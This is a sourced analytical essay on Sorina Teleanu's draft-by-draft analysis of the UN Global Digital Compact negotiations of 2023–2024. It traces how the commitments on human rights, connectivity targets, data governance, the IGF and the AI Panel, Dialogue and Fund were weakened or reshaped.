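# Sorina Teleanu's tracking and analysis of the Global Digital Compact negotiations, 2023–2024

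## What was being negotiated, and how did Sorina Teleanu follow it?

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement among United Nations member states on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. Its five objectives, all present in outline from the first draft, are to close digital divides, to widen participation in the digital economy, to keep the online space open, safe and respectful of human rights, to improve the governance of data, and to strengthen the international governance of AI. Two ambassadors, the co-facilitators, ran the negotiations and wrote the drafts. Sorina Teleanu, Director of Knowledge at Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, compared the drafts, explained them to diplomats and other audiences,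 and published a book on the result in November 2024.

CircleID's *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates* describes the Compact as a non-binding agreement, so governments made political promises in it but took on no treaty obligations. Renata Dwan, special adviser to the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, explained this choice at a public session in May 2024, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Stocktaking exercise of the Global Digital Compact process* (2024). She argued that conventions can take five years to negotiate and are meant to last forever, whereas technology calls for more agile documents with regular reviews. Wording matters a great deal in a text that no court can enforce. It is much easier to see that a government has missed a numerical target than that it has failed to "promote" something, so a changed verb or a deleted number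 may be the most important change to a commitment between two drafts.

### From a proposal to a first draft

Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* page traces the idea for the compact to a 2019 report by a UN high-level panel on digital cooperation and to the Secretary-General's 2020 roadmap. In the 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact to set out "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". The report's short list of possible subjects included universal internet access, avoiding internet fragmentation, human rights online and the regulation of AI.

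In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators. On 10 October 2023 the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia took over, according to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia therefore wrote the negotiating drafts. (One entry in Digital Watch's timeline mistakenly lists Rwanda and Zambia for 2023–2024, but the main text of the same page lists the correct pair.)

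The 2023 consultations were fairly open. The Envoy on Technology's office took written contributions until 30 April. From 27 March to 14 June, the co-facilitators held eight "deep dives", thematic sessions on subjects such as connectivity, data protection and AI, which outsiders could join remotely. Dwan later cited the call for written contributions as one of the things that had worked, because anyone could see what the European Union, China or Nokia had asked for.

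In May 2023, while the deep dives were still running, Guterres issued a policy brief with proposals in eight areas, including an advisory mechanism on digital human rights and a high-level advisory body for AI. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact* also records a proposal for an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which the Secretary-General would convene to follow up on the Compact. The first draft left out the forum. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, treats this omission in its *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) as a sign that the co-facilitators had listened to the technical community, meaning the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running. The co-facilitators published an issues paper in September 2023 and an outline of "structural elements" in February 2024. They took comments on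 the outline until 8 March and released the first draft, called the zero draft, on 1 April.

### The older agreements behind the text

The unease about a new forum makes sense only in light of the arrangements that came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). *WSIS Backgrounder* (Teleanu, 2024) set out the history that readers would need to understand the Compact. The summit's first meeting, in Geneva in 2003, produced a declaration of principles and a plan of action with eleven "action lines" on matters such as infrastructure, capacity building and media, which UN agencies still share the work of facilitating. The second, in Tunis in 2005, produced the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and civil society, which first met in 2006. The General Assembly renewed the IGF's mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten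 in 2015, so it was due to expire in 2025, the year of the twenty-year review known as WSIS+20. States were therefore negotiating the Compact a year before they had to decide the future of the existing arrangements.

Teleanu noted that people often cite the part of the IGF's mandate about discussing public policy but ignore the part that allows the forum to identify emerging issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations.

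WSIS matters for a further reason. Its documents are a store of "agreed language", wording that states have accepted once and can reuse when they fail to agree on something new. A delegation that cannot get the sentence it wants will usually tolerate one that its government has already approved. Old ambiguities come back with the old words, however. The Tunis text called for "enhanced cooperation", a phrase about governments' role in international internet policy, and a UN working group met from 2016 to 2018 without agreeing on what to do about it. In August 2024 the phrase turned up again in the fourth revision of the Compact, where DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) read it as a possible opening for new intergovernmental bodies on internet policy. (DNSRF is the DNS Research Federation, which studies internet governance.)

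### The drafts, and the closing of the doors

| Text | Date in 2024 | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | Public |
| Rev.1 | 15 May | Public |
| Rev.2 | 26 June | Public |
| Rev.3 | Dated 11 July, circulated 12 July | States only; copies leaked |
| Rev.4 | 27 August | Unofficial copy in circulation from 28 August |
| Adopted text | 22 September | Public |

In the early rounds, states commented on the draft and the co-facilitators revised it. IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, noted that Rev.1 drew on written submissions and on a first reading on 2–3 May. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) gives Rev.1's release date as 15 May. In a letter of 3 June, Eneström and Milambo told delegations that they hoped to circulate Rev.2 before a meeting on 20 June and to reach consensus before the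 High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on its development goals. But the United Nations' text of Rev.2, *Global Digital Compact* (2024), is dated 26 June, after that meeting was due to take place.

The co-facilitators tried to conclude the negotiations with Rev.3, which they sent to states on Friday 12 July under the silence procedure. The page header of the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) reads "Draft Under Silence Procedure". Under this procedure, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), a text stands as presented unless a delegation objects before a deadline. An objection "breaks" the silence and sends the matter back to consultation. The General Assembly adopted the method during the Covid-19 pandemic, when delegates could not meet. It spares the drafters another round of line-by-line bargaining, but it forces every government that dislikes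 a paragraph to accept it or object on the record.

Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, lists the objectors as the European Union, the G77 (the main group of developing countries), the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor of internet policy writing in DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), reports objections from more than ten states and also names Russia. The evidence favours 16 July as the date of both the deadline and the objections, although Kleinwächter gives 17 July. ICANN announced the deadline in advance as 16 July at 15:00 New York time, and Veni Markovski, ICANN's representative at the UN, wrote on 17 July that objections had arrived before it. Kleinwächter's newsletter also misdates the Compact's planned adoption to September 2021, so its dates are weak evidence.

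The accounts also differ on what effect the objections had. Kleinwächter says they amounted to a rejection of the text, while Markovski and DNSRF say they reopened only the disputed passages. Surasky's list of those passages supports the second account, although the list is broad, covering internet governance, AI governance, and follow-up to the Compact.

From this point outsiders had very little to go on, because the co-facilitators never officially published Rev.3 and the talks continued among member states alone. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) protested on 19 July that this revision, unlike every earlier one, was not public. Well-connected organisations still saw the draft in time to lobby on it, while others had to wait for a copy. Surasky dates the leak of Rev.3 to the days after the silence was broken, but Markovski mentions ICANN webinars that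 had gone through its wording on 15 July, while the silence procedure was still running.

The Envoy's office held one more online session for outsiders, on 22 August. DNSRF describes two-minute statements with no real debate, and calls it the first chance to comment since the talks had closed. In a letter to the co-facilitators on 19 August, the Internet Governance Forum (2024) was still commenting on Rev.3 and called the process "challenging for all stakeholders". Rev.4 was circulating by 28 August, when Fiona Alexander (2024) sent a copy to an ICANN mailing list. She had received it from several people that morning and understood that it too was under silence procedure.

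Another version followed Rev.4. By 15 September, Gatto (2024), in *Latest on GDC*, was sharing a table that compared six versions, one more than the zero draft and its four numbered revisions. Wainaina and Marani, in *A New Era In Digital Governance*, report that the co-facilitators published the final version shortly before the Summit. Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact during the opening of the Summit, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The leaders adopted the Pact, and the Compact with it, the same day.

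### Teleanu's part

Teleanu had no seat in these negotiations. According to her College of Europe biography, she has worked in internet and digital policy for more than 15 years, including as an adviser in the Romanian parliament and as a Romanian government representative in ICANN's committee of governments. At Diplo she does research, teaches, and briefs diplomats.

There was demand for such briefings. Henri Monceau of the Francophonie, the organisation of French-speaking states, moderated the May 2024 session with Dwan. He recalled meeting delegations in New York a year earlier that had no digital experts and very few staff. A Belgian diplomat in Geneva said that colleagues in New York, where the negotiations took place, kept sending questions to Geneva, where the expertise was.

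Diplo also runs the Geneva Internet Platform, which holds briefings for diplomatic missions, and Digital Watch, a website that follows digital policy. Much of what Digital Watch publishes has no byline, including its news items on the revisions, such as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024), which overlap with Teleanu's interests. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is also unsigned. It was a March 2024 experiment in which Diplo used an in-house AI tool and material from its training exercises to produce three mock drafts of the Compact. These are Diplo's work, and only the signed work can count as evidence of what Teleanu herself thought.

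The earliest items on the list are three Geneva Internet Platform briefings for "tech attachés", the diplomats who cover technology at missions in Geneva. According to Digital Watch, the briefings covered how the IGF, WSIS and the Compact fit together (February 2023), the policy brief (May 2023) and the zero draft (April 2024). Digital Watch doesn't name the speakers, but Teleanu was probably involved, since briefing diplomats is part of her job.

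Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* page for the zero draft presents the full text with a "reading" by Teleanu, an online commentary on the draft. Its *Global Digital Compact* (2024) page for Rev.1, the May revision, does the same.

On 28 May 2024, Teleanu presented slides to a Caribbean audience in connection with the IGF for small island developing states. The slides are the fullest signed record of her work during the negotiations. After covering the history of WSIS, she traced the Compact's themes through seven documents, from *Our Common Agenda* to Rev.1. She then went through Rev.1 section by section, noting changes from the zero draft and adding questions. She set many of the commitments beside needs that Caribbean and small-island participants had identified in April 2023. On connectivity, for example, participants had asked for infrastructure that could withstand natural hazards,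 and Teleanu asked whether the drafters had missed an opportunity by leaving out submarine cables.

Two days later she joined Dwan and Monceau at the WSIS Forum session in Geneva mentioned earlier. Monceau asked what was missing from the draft. Teleanu wanted more clarity on how states would carry it out, and more attention to what developing countries were saying about their own needs, starting with electricity. The transcript is reliable for the general sense of what she said, but not for her exact words. Software produced it, and Digital Watch warns that it may contain errors. One of her remarks appears partly under Monceau's name, and where a speaker evidently said "WSIS plus 20", the software transcribed "OSS" and then summarised a discussion of the Open Source Summit.

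The book, *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, came out with an online launch on 8 November 2024, 47 days after the Compact was adopted. Internet Society's *WEBCAST 8 NOV* (2024) describes the book as the product of 18 months spent following the process. Diplo's launch notice, *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* (2024), recommends it to policymakers, digital diplomats and others who would have to put the Compact into practice.

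The most detailed description of the book's contents is its preface, which Diplo's *Just-in-time publication* (2024) reproduces without naming the writer. According to the preface, Teleanu tracks changes across the successive drafts, connects particular provisions with wording from WSIS, the UN's Economic and Social Council and other processes, and uses colour coding to separate fact from interpretation. The preface also calls the analysis balanced and diligent, but Teleanu invited the writer to contribute it, so this praise carries less weight than the description. The colour coding is a stronger point in the book's favour, because readers who distrust her interpretation can ignore it and still use the comparison of texts.

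The preface limits the book's evidence to the "publicly available" preparatory work. The co-facilitators released the drafts up to Rev.2 themselves, but Rev.3 and Rev.4 can only have been available as leaked or unofficial copies. Comparing two such copies can show an outsider that a phrase was removed, but not which government wanted it removed.

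## How did she compare the drafts, and what did she find outside AI?

In her slides of 28 May 2024, Teleanu used the same format for nearly every part of Rev.1. She summarised a group of commitments, using red type for wording that the co-facilitators had edited, added or deleted since the zero draft. She listed the key changes beside the summary, usually with paragraph numbers, and put her own questions under the heading "Reflections". Among the changes, she recorded that the drafters had removed a commitment to recognise a common standard for digital public goods (open-source software, data and standards that anyone can reuse). She also asked what they meant by "digital public infrastructure".

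An unsigned Digital Watch post on Rev.1 has many of the same entries as Teleanu's signed slides, some word for word, so the two lists probably come from the same work. But the post leaves out the removal of that standard and a weakening of the draft's human rights provisions, which Teleanu recorded. The slides are therefore the better record of the changes as well as of her opinions.

Her earlier slide traces the Compact's themes in a table with a column for each of the seven documents and a row for each theme, so each row shows where a theme ended up. Applying human rights online was a separate item in *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's policy brief and the deep dives. Later documents first treated it as cross-cutting, then placed it under the objective on a safe and open digital space. "Digital commons" also lost its heading and became part of the objective on digital divides.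 However, the table tracks only headings, and a theme can lose its heading but keep its substance. Human rights, for example, still had four paragraphs of its own in both the zero draft and Rev.1.

She then repeated most of the slides, adding a box for the needs that Caribbean and small-island participants had named. They had asked for internet exchange points (where networks hand traffic to one another), better use of the funds that governments set aside for universal access, help for Caribbean countries to collect and update data, and policy that did not simply copy European models. Teleanu did not score the draft against this list. Rev.1 matched some of the needs fairly well, such as by promising more money for data and statistics, particularly in developing countries. The list is a useful test because it was written a year before the zero draft, so participants were describing their own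 problems rather than reacting to the co-facilitators' wording.

### The human rights advisory service

The proposed UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service, which would advise governments, companies and others on human rights and technology, is the clearest example of what this kind of comparison can reveal. In the zero draft, states "request" the Secretary-General to submit a proposal for the service, which the General Assembly would consider at its 79th session, beginning in September 2024. The verb gives the Secretary-General a task and a deadline, which ensures that governments would have a proposal to decide on. It does not create the service, since the Assembly could still reject the proposal.

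In Rev.1, states "support" the Secretary-General's call for the service. This requires less than a request would, because nobody has to write a proposal and the Assembly does not have to consider one. Rev.1 also added that the service would sit within the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and be funded by voluntary contributions. Teleanu noted the new verb and the additions, and asked what supporting the call meant and whether anyone had shown willingness to contribute money. The second question was a good one, because a service that depends on voluntary funds may never open even if every government supports it.

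Her slides stop there because Rev.2 came out a month later. An unsigned Digital Watch post on Rev.2 set the three versions side by side and called the newest one "lighter". In the United Nations text of Rev.2, governments "take note of" OHCHR's ongoing efforts to give advice, including by establishing the service. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* defines both terms as neutral, expressing "neither approval nor disapproval". The Assembly adopted this definition on 7 September 2001, according to its record of the decision. A government could therefore accept the Rev.2 paragraph without having an opinion on the service.

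The rest of the sentence was weakened too. In the zero draft, states wanted the service and the Secretary-General would design it. In Rev.2, states merely observed that OHCHR was already providing it. Rev.2 also dropped the reference to voluntary funds and left OHCHR to manage "within existing resources".

The adopted text did not restore the request. In a later review, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation treats the reduction of OHCHR's role during the negotiations as one of the Compact's major problems.

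### Targets, data, the IGF and the review

Elsewhere the drafts moved in more than one direction, as a comparison of the three public versions shows.

| Provision | Zero draft | Rev.1 | Rev.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet speed | At least 10 Mb/s for everyone | Same figure | "Sufficient speeds" |
| International data governance | Commitment to develop frameworks | Talks on a "framework", starting in the 79th session | Talks on "arrangements", with co-facilitators appointed by the 81st session |
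| IGF | A role in maintaining a "universal, free and secure" internet | "Central forum" for discussing public policy | Central role in discussion kept; key role in carrying out the Compact added |
| High-level review | Every two years from the 80th session | One meeting, in the 81st session | First meeting in the 82nd session, frequency undecided |

Removing the 10 Mb/s speed target made progress much harder to measure. In May, Teleanu had used the target as her example of a detailed, specific commitment, and two days later Dwan praised the draft's concrete targets as a lesson learned from WSIS. By 26 June, the figure had been replaced by a goal of speed and reliability good enough for "meaningful use" of the internet, which any government can interpret generously. Rev.2 still had other numerical goals, including basic broadband costing less than 2 percent of the average income of the poorest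 40 percent, basic digital skills for 80 percent of people, and 50 percent more financing for development data. It also added a date, 2050, to the target for net-zero equipment, although states would now only "aim to ensure" that equipment was designed to be able to meet it.

The co-facilitators first made the data proposal more concrete, then loosened it. The zero draft contained a broad commitment to develop international and national frameworks, and invited two existing UN bodies, the Statistical Commission and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), to convene a process on common definitions. Rev.1 replaced the invitation with a new negotiation under the General Assembly to seek consensus by 2030. Teleanu asked whether governments were ready for such international frameworks. Rev.2 suggests that some were not. It replaced "framework" with "arrangements", listed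 what these "could include" rather than what they would contain, and dropped the 2030 date. The new talks would also build on a dialogue within the CSTD.

She also recorded that Rev.1 had dropped a commitment to implement "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely where people can rely on its protection. The drafters removed the concept's name but kept part of its wording. Rev.1 still called for mechanisms that would let data "flow with trust", and Rev.2 added "with trust" to another paragraph.

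The IGF passage is the one place in the slides where Teleanu could give the reason for a change. The zero draft had credited the forum with a role in maintaining the internet at its "governance, content and technical layers", and called it a "durable bottom-up" platform. Rev.1 replaced both phrases with a description based on the Tunis text of 2005 and added a promise of financial support. Teleanu quoted the drafters' explanation that they did "not seek to prejudice the forthcoming WSIS+20 review", which would consider the forum's mandate. This explanation makes the change look more like caution about deciding a question that belonged to another negotiation. Without it, a reader could easily have taken the shorter passage for a demotion of the IGF.

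The high-level review became later and less frequent over successive drafts. Under the zero draft, leaders would have assessed progress every two years, starting in the session that opened in September 2025, and agreed a "Progress Declaration" each time. Rev.1 provided for a single meeting, in the session a year later, and no declaration. Rev.2 postponed the meeting by another year, to the session opening in September 2027, but left open the possibility of repeating it. The zero draft also gave the Secretary-General 12 months to map who would carry out which commitments. Rev.1 kept the request for a map but set no deadline.

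### What she thought was missing

When the co-facilitators presented the zero draft to states, they said they wanted a forward-looking and "action-oriented" compact, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*. Teleanu judged the next draft by much the same standard. She asked which commitments were "truly actionable" and listed the verbs that worried her: support, call for, promote, encourage, foster, pool, mainstream.

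Many of her other questions were about undefined terms. She asked whether affordable access meant the same thing as affordable connectivity, and what the draft's appeals to companies required of them. The draft also called on social media platforms to be accountable for abuses, and she asked whose abuses these were. This matters because holding a platform responsible for what its users post is much more demanding than holding it responsible for what its own staff do. She also asked whether the commitments on online safety contained anything that governments had not said before.

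At the WSIS Forum on 30 May, Teleanu turned from the draft's wording to what it left out. Dwan named two gaps, the means of implementation and funding. She thought the first was normal, since a text for heads of state has to stay strategic and officials can work out the details in the following year. Teleanu agreed that the means of implementation were missing but was less willing to leave them for later. She said the Secretary-General was due to produce a plan, but governments still had room to say how they saw the work being done, and by which UN agencies. The Digital Watch transcript runs Monceau's opening question and Dwan's answer together as one speech, but the change of speaker is clear from the content.

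She also thought the paragraph on training public officials was too narrow. It covered only the skills needed to run digital public services, including cybersecurity, but officials need training in many more areas. The negotiations themselves support her point, since small delegations struggled to find anyone who knew the subject. Rev.2 kept the same limit.

Her remarks on local needs and languages reflected what she had been hearing from African and Arab participants. The draft said that solutions should suit local realities, and she wanted more attention to this. She said that multilingualism appeared mainly in connection with digital skills. This slightly understated what Rev.1 covered, since it also listed support for linguistic and cultural diversity among its principles and asked platforms to publish their terms of service in local languages. But the principle was general and committed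 nobody to much, and the new multilingualism commitment in Rev.2 applied only to AI systems.

### The argument about duplication

Much of the discussion in Geneva that week was about whether the Compact would duplicate existing UN work. A Belgian diplomat asked how the old and new arrangements would fit together. Teleanu replied that people kept talking about duplication without checking for it. She argued that if they went through the specific proposals, they would find "not much new": a high-level review, some AI bodies, and a process on data governance. The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, which had worried about new forums, had already thanked the co-facilitators for reducing the duplication proposed earlier, in its *Statement to the GDC Rev1 Meeting* (2024) on 21 May.

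Teleanu thought the worry was partly justified. Missions with few staff might struggle to cover separate reviews of the Compact, WSIS and the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan. Geneva diplomats also had reason to ask how a data process in New York would relate to the CSTD, which already worked on the subject. She proposed closer coordination in both cases. She expected renegotiating the WSIS documents to be painful for everyone, and preferred that states check what they had achieved and help local communities with the rest.

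Dwan had already complained that people in Geneva were concentrating on bodies and mechanisms and neglecting the Compact's ambition. She expected most of the implementation to happen in countries and regions, through partnerships. A delegate whom she addressed as Indian then asked for a single UN body for all technology, because his country found it hard to be heard at so many events. Dwan answered that digital policy could not sit "in one house", since health, agriculture and the environment all have a digital side. She said the Envoy's office could help with coordination, but doubted that anyone could reduce the number of events. She accepted that the timing of the high-level review might need rethinking.

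Teleanu's test is a sensible way to deal with vague complaints, and it narrows the dispute to two or three proposals. But it doesn't fully answer the Indian delegate. A new meeting that duplicates nothing may still need a diplomat to prepare for it, attend it and report home. For a small mission, the problem is the total number of meetings, and counting only the new ones understates it.

### The limits of comparing drafts

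Comparing drafts shows that wording changed between two dates, but seldom who asked for the change. The adopted text, in the United Nations' *Annex I*, says that digital divides pose challenges for many countries, "in particular developing countries". Those four words are missing from the same sentence in Rev.1 and present in Rev.2, so the co-facilitators added them between 15 May and 26 June. The G77 is a likely source of the request, but neither the drafts nor the letter that accompanied Rev.1 confirms this. In that letter, Eneström and Milambo (2024) acknowledged states' inputs without naming any state.

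Records of what governments said can fill part of this gap. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), which is also unsigned, lists the G77 and China, Iran, Nigeria and Switzerland as asking for a clear reference to WSIS and its outcomes. The zero draft had such a reference, and Rev.1 made it more exact by naming the Geneva and Tunis documents. This suggests that the requests influenced the text, but several delegations made the same request, and any of them could have been decisive.

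A comparison also cannot settle whether a change is an improvement. The technical coalition and Chris Buckridge both noticed real changes in Rev.1 but reacted differently. The coalition welcomed the draft for its stronger references to WSIS. Buckridge, giving a first reaction on an ICANN mailing list, thought it had diluted the role of non-governmental participants, who would now merely be invited to processes run by governments.

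The Internet Society took a different approach in its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), dated 31 May, which marks most of the paragraphs it selects from Rev.1 as "concerning" or "positive" and proposes new wording, with a motive for each proposal. Gaballa (2024), in *Global Digital Compact rev.1 Matrix*, presented it to an ICANN mailing list as the organisation's own views. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.2 Matrix* (2024) followed on 1 July, five days after Rev.2. These tables were more useful than Teleanu's slides to a delegate about to speak in a negotiation, because they supplied sentences to propose. They also show what one lobbyist wanted. In May, the Internet Society wanted to delete a statement that data governance had evolved in a "fragmented and uncoordinated" way, arguing that many regions already agreed on core privacy principles. Rev.2 dropped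 "fragmented" and kept "uncoordinated". This may have been a partial concession to the Internet Society, a concession to a government that held the same view, or ordinary editing.

The tables are weaker as a record of how the text changed. The Internet Society marked the paragraph on network coverage as positive in both drafts and listed the same successful local projects each time, but did not mention that the 10 Mb/s goal had been dropped from the second. It may not have minded, since the new version mentioned community networks, which it supports. Both tables also omit the human rights paragraphs, so a delegate who relied on them would not have learned that the request for an advisory service had become an expression of support and then a neutral note. Teleanu had noticed the first change within two weeks of Rev.1's release, because she went through the sections in order, whether or not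 she had an amendment to propose.

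## How did the AI provisions change from the zero draft to the adopted text?

Every draft of the Compact had a separate objective on AI, which proposed more bodies than any other objective. The zero draft proposed a Scientific Panel to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, a Global Dialogue for experts to compare ways of governing it, and a Global Fund to pay for training, data and computing power. States adopted the Panel and the Dialogue with far less detail about their work, and replaced the Fund with "financing options".

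| Text | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Six-monthly reports, early warning, common methods and definitions (49a) | Yearly, with experts from civil society, academia, companies and government (49b) | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 (50b, 51) |
| Rev.1 | Adds emerging technologies; reports at no set interval; no early warning (53a) | Yearly Contact Group of government experts instead (53b) | "Initial amount" of $100 million (60, 61) |
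| Rev.2 | AI only; yearly reports; no work on methods or definitions (54a) | Yearly Dialogue of member states (54b) | No sum or launch date (62) |
| Rev.3 | Assessments, but no mention of reports (55a) | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders"; no interval (55b) | No Fund; "innovative financing options" (62) |
| Rev.4 | Still present, according to Alexander | Still present, according to Alexander | Not in Alexander's summary |
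| Adopted text | Close to Rev.3, with "Independent" in the name (56a) | Close to Rev.3, without the link to the Panel (56b) | No Fund; "innovative voluntary financing options" (63) |

The evidence for what Rev.4 contained is second-hand. Alexander wrote on the morning she received Rev.4 that it kept the new AI panel and "annual dialogue". Neither Rev.3 nor the adopted text calls the Dialogue annual, so she was probably using its familiar name. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) describes Rev.4 as only slightly different from Rev.3.

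### The Scientific Panel

Under the United Nations zero draft, the Panel would have reported every six months, given early warning "as necessary", and supported academic partnerships. It would also have supported common definitions of AI and common methods of assessing it. Without these, two countries that study the same risk may be unable to compare their results.

In Rev.1, the co-facilitators widened the Panel's subject to "AI and Emerging Technologies" and removed the six-month interval, the early warning and the academic partnerships from its duties. They also added "mitigation measures" to its work on methods and definitions. Teleanu lists only the wider subject among her key changes, but she marks each deleted duty in her diagram of the new bodies. Digital Watch's unsigned post on Rev.1 mentions only the wider subject.

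Beside her list, Teleanu asked, "What exactly is the Panel expected to do? What happens with its outputs?" The United Nations text of Rev.1 partly answers the first question by listing assessments, reports and work on methods, but it leaves the Panel's terms of reference to later talks. It does not answer the second question. It names no recipient for the reports and does not instruct the government experts who were to meet each year to read them. Because nobody would have to respond to the Panel's work, it could have no influence even if it were excellent.

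Rev.2 partly addressed her points. In the United Nations text, the Panel would publish annual reports, and these "would" inform the Global Dialogue. The co-facilitators also limited the Panel to AI again, required balanced geographic representation, and replaced the work on methods, definitions and mitigation with the task of identifying knowledge gaps and emerging issues. Digital Watch's unsigned post on Rev.2 records the return to AI alone and the removal of the work on methods. Only the texts show the new annual schedule and the geographic requirement.

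In the United Nations text of Rev.3, the commitment to annual reports is gone, and the Dialogue only "could" draw on the Panel's work. Surasky compared Rev.2 and Rev.3 in August 2024 but missed the loss of the reports, arguably the most important change to the Panel in that draft. The adopted text drops even the optional link between the two bodies.

The Panel gained the label "independent" during the negotiations. In the zero draft, the word described the assessments. In Rev.3 it described the Panel, and in the adopted paragraph, which appears in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, it is part of the Panel's name. But a panel's independence depends mostly on who chooses its members, and states left this to negotiations that ended in August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific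 Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

### From Dialogue to Contact Group and back

The zero draft listed who would attend the Global Dialogue: experts from civil society, academia, the technical community and companies, and government AI safety institutes (public bodies that study and test advanced AI) or similar offices. They would share good practices, work towards compatible safety frameworks, and promote standards developed through national AI Safety Summits. These provisions would have connected the UN to work some governments had begun outside it.

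Rev.1 replaced the Dialogue with an International Contact Group on AI Governance. Only government experts responsible for AI safety and governance would have seats. Everyone else would support the group's work from outside, including through AI for Good, ITU's yearly AI conference. The group would meet annually alongside major UN meetings. Rev.1 also dropped the reference to the AI Safety Summits.

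Teleanu recorded the replacement and noted that the group would still meet every year. She then asked, apparently sceptically, "What really changed?" Much of the agenda had stayed the same, but her diagram marks the removal of civil society, academia, the technical community and the private sector from the list of participants. That is a large change for a body that would discuss AI safety practices, since companies build most of the systems.

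In Rev.2, the co-facilitators restored the Dialogue's name but not its original participants, who had included companies and academics. Only member states would meet, and other stakeholders could contribute only "inputs". Digital Watch's post describes this as a return to the idea of a Global Dialogue with lighter language about its role. That is accurate about the role, because governments would have discussed risk management and safety frameworks under Rev.1 but would build shared understandings and "emerging best practices" under Rev.2. However, the post does not mention that the meeting was still for governments only, so a reader could easily assume that companies and academics were included again.

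Rev.3 reopened the Dialogue to participants other than governments, describing them as "all relevant stakeholders". It also dropped the requirement for a yearly meeting and the statement of the Dialogue's purpose. Surasky notes both cuts and concludes that every change he lists in the AI section removes precision or scope. He is right about the yearly meeting and the purpose, but he overlooks the wider participation. Still, the new phrase is a weaker guarantee than the zero draft's list, since somebody has to decide who is relevant. The adopted text keeps the phrase.

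### Teleanu and Dwan describe the same draft

At the WSIS Forum on 30 May 2024, two weeks after Rev.1 came out, Teleanu and Renata Dwan gave different accounts of these proposals. According to Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript, Teleanu said that the Panel was supposed to reach a consensus on risks and that there was a new contact group. She ended with "No?", and Dwan spoke next.

Dwan described three AI proposals. The first was the Panel, which was meant more to give all countries access to information about trends than to look at risk. It would do this through "horizon scanning", the systematic search for early signs of new developments. The second was an annual global dialogue among the "appropriate actors" to compare the governance approaches countries were developing. She said groups of states were already doing a lot of this outside the UN. The third was a fund to help countries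 gather large data sets and develop skills and computing capacity together.

Rev.1 supports Teleanu's description of the Panel, except that she left out opportunities. The Panel's first task was to conduct "scientific risk and evidence-based opportunity assessments", so risk was central. The same paragraph mentions horizon scanning only as a source the Panel would draw on. Her word "consensus" also has a basis in the draft, which committed states to "promote scientific consensus" on AI and emerging technologies.

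Teleanu was also right about the Contact Group. The annual dialogue Dwan described was in the zero draft, but Rev.1 had replaced it with the Contact Group. Her account of what participants would do still fits Rev.1 fairly well, because the group was also meant to make different governance approaches work together. Her account of the fund fits Rev.1 too.

Four weeks later, Rev.2 restored the name that Dwan had used. It is unclear from the transcript whether she knew the co-facilitators were considering this or was simply thinking of the earlier draft.

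The Indian delegate who wanted a single UN body for technology also asked where the Panel and the Fund would be housed, but Dwan did not say. Rev.1 specified this only for the Fund, which would come under the Secretary-General's authority. The Panel would be "under the auspices of the UN", a phrase that does not identify any office.

### The Global Fund

In the zero draft, states asked the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. It would support data sets, training, AI applications for development, and enough computing power to run existing AI models on local data. The fund was to launch in 2025 with a "target amount" of 100 million US dollars from voluntary public, private and philanthropic contributions.

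Rev.1 changed the target to an "initial amount". This is slightly firmer, because an initial amount is what a fund has when it opens, even if it could have opened without meeting a target. Teleanu's slides give the figure as $100 million at launch but do not mark the new wording. She did mark a change to the computing provision, from which the drafters had removed the limit to existing models and local data. The Fund could therefore, in principle, have supported the development of new models.

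Closing the session in Geneva on 30 May, Henri Monceau said the Francophonie favoured creating a fund because including young people in the digital economy meant training them, which costs money.

Rev.2 removed the fund's 100 million dollar figure, launch date and detailed list of tasks. Digital Watch's post notes the missing sum, and without a figure nobody could later show that contributions had fallen short. The Secretary-General would still establish a fund, consult possible contributors and report on progress within 12 months.

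Rev.3 no longer included the fund. States instead invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for the General Assembly to consider, which Surasky calls a timid invitation. In Rev.2, the preceding sentence had encouraged more "public and private investment" in AI skills and capacity. In Rev.3, it encouraged investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". Surasky does not mention this edit, but it shifts the expected funding away from governments, which is consistent with removing a fund they might have felt pressure to pay into.

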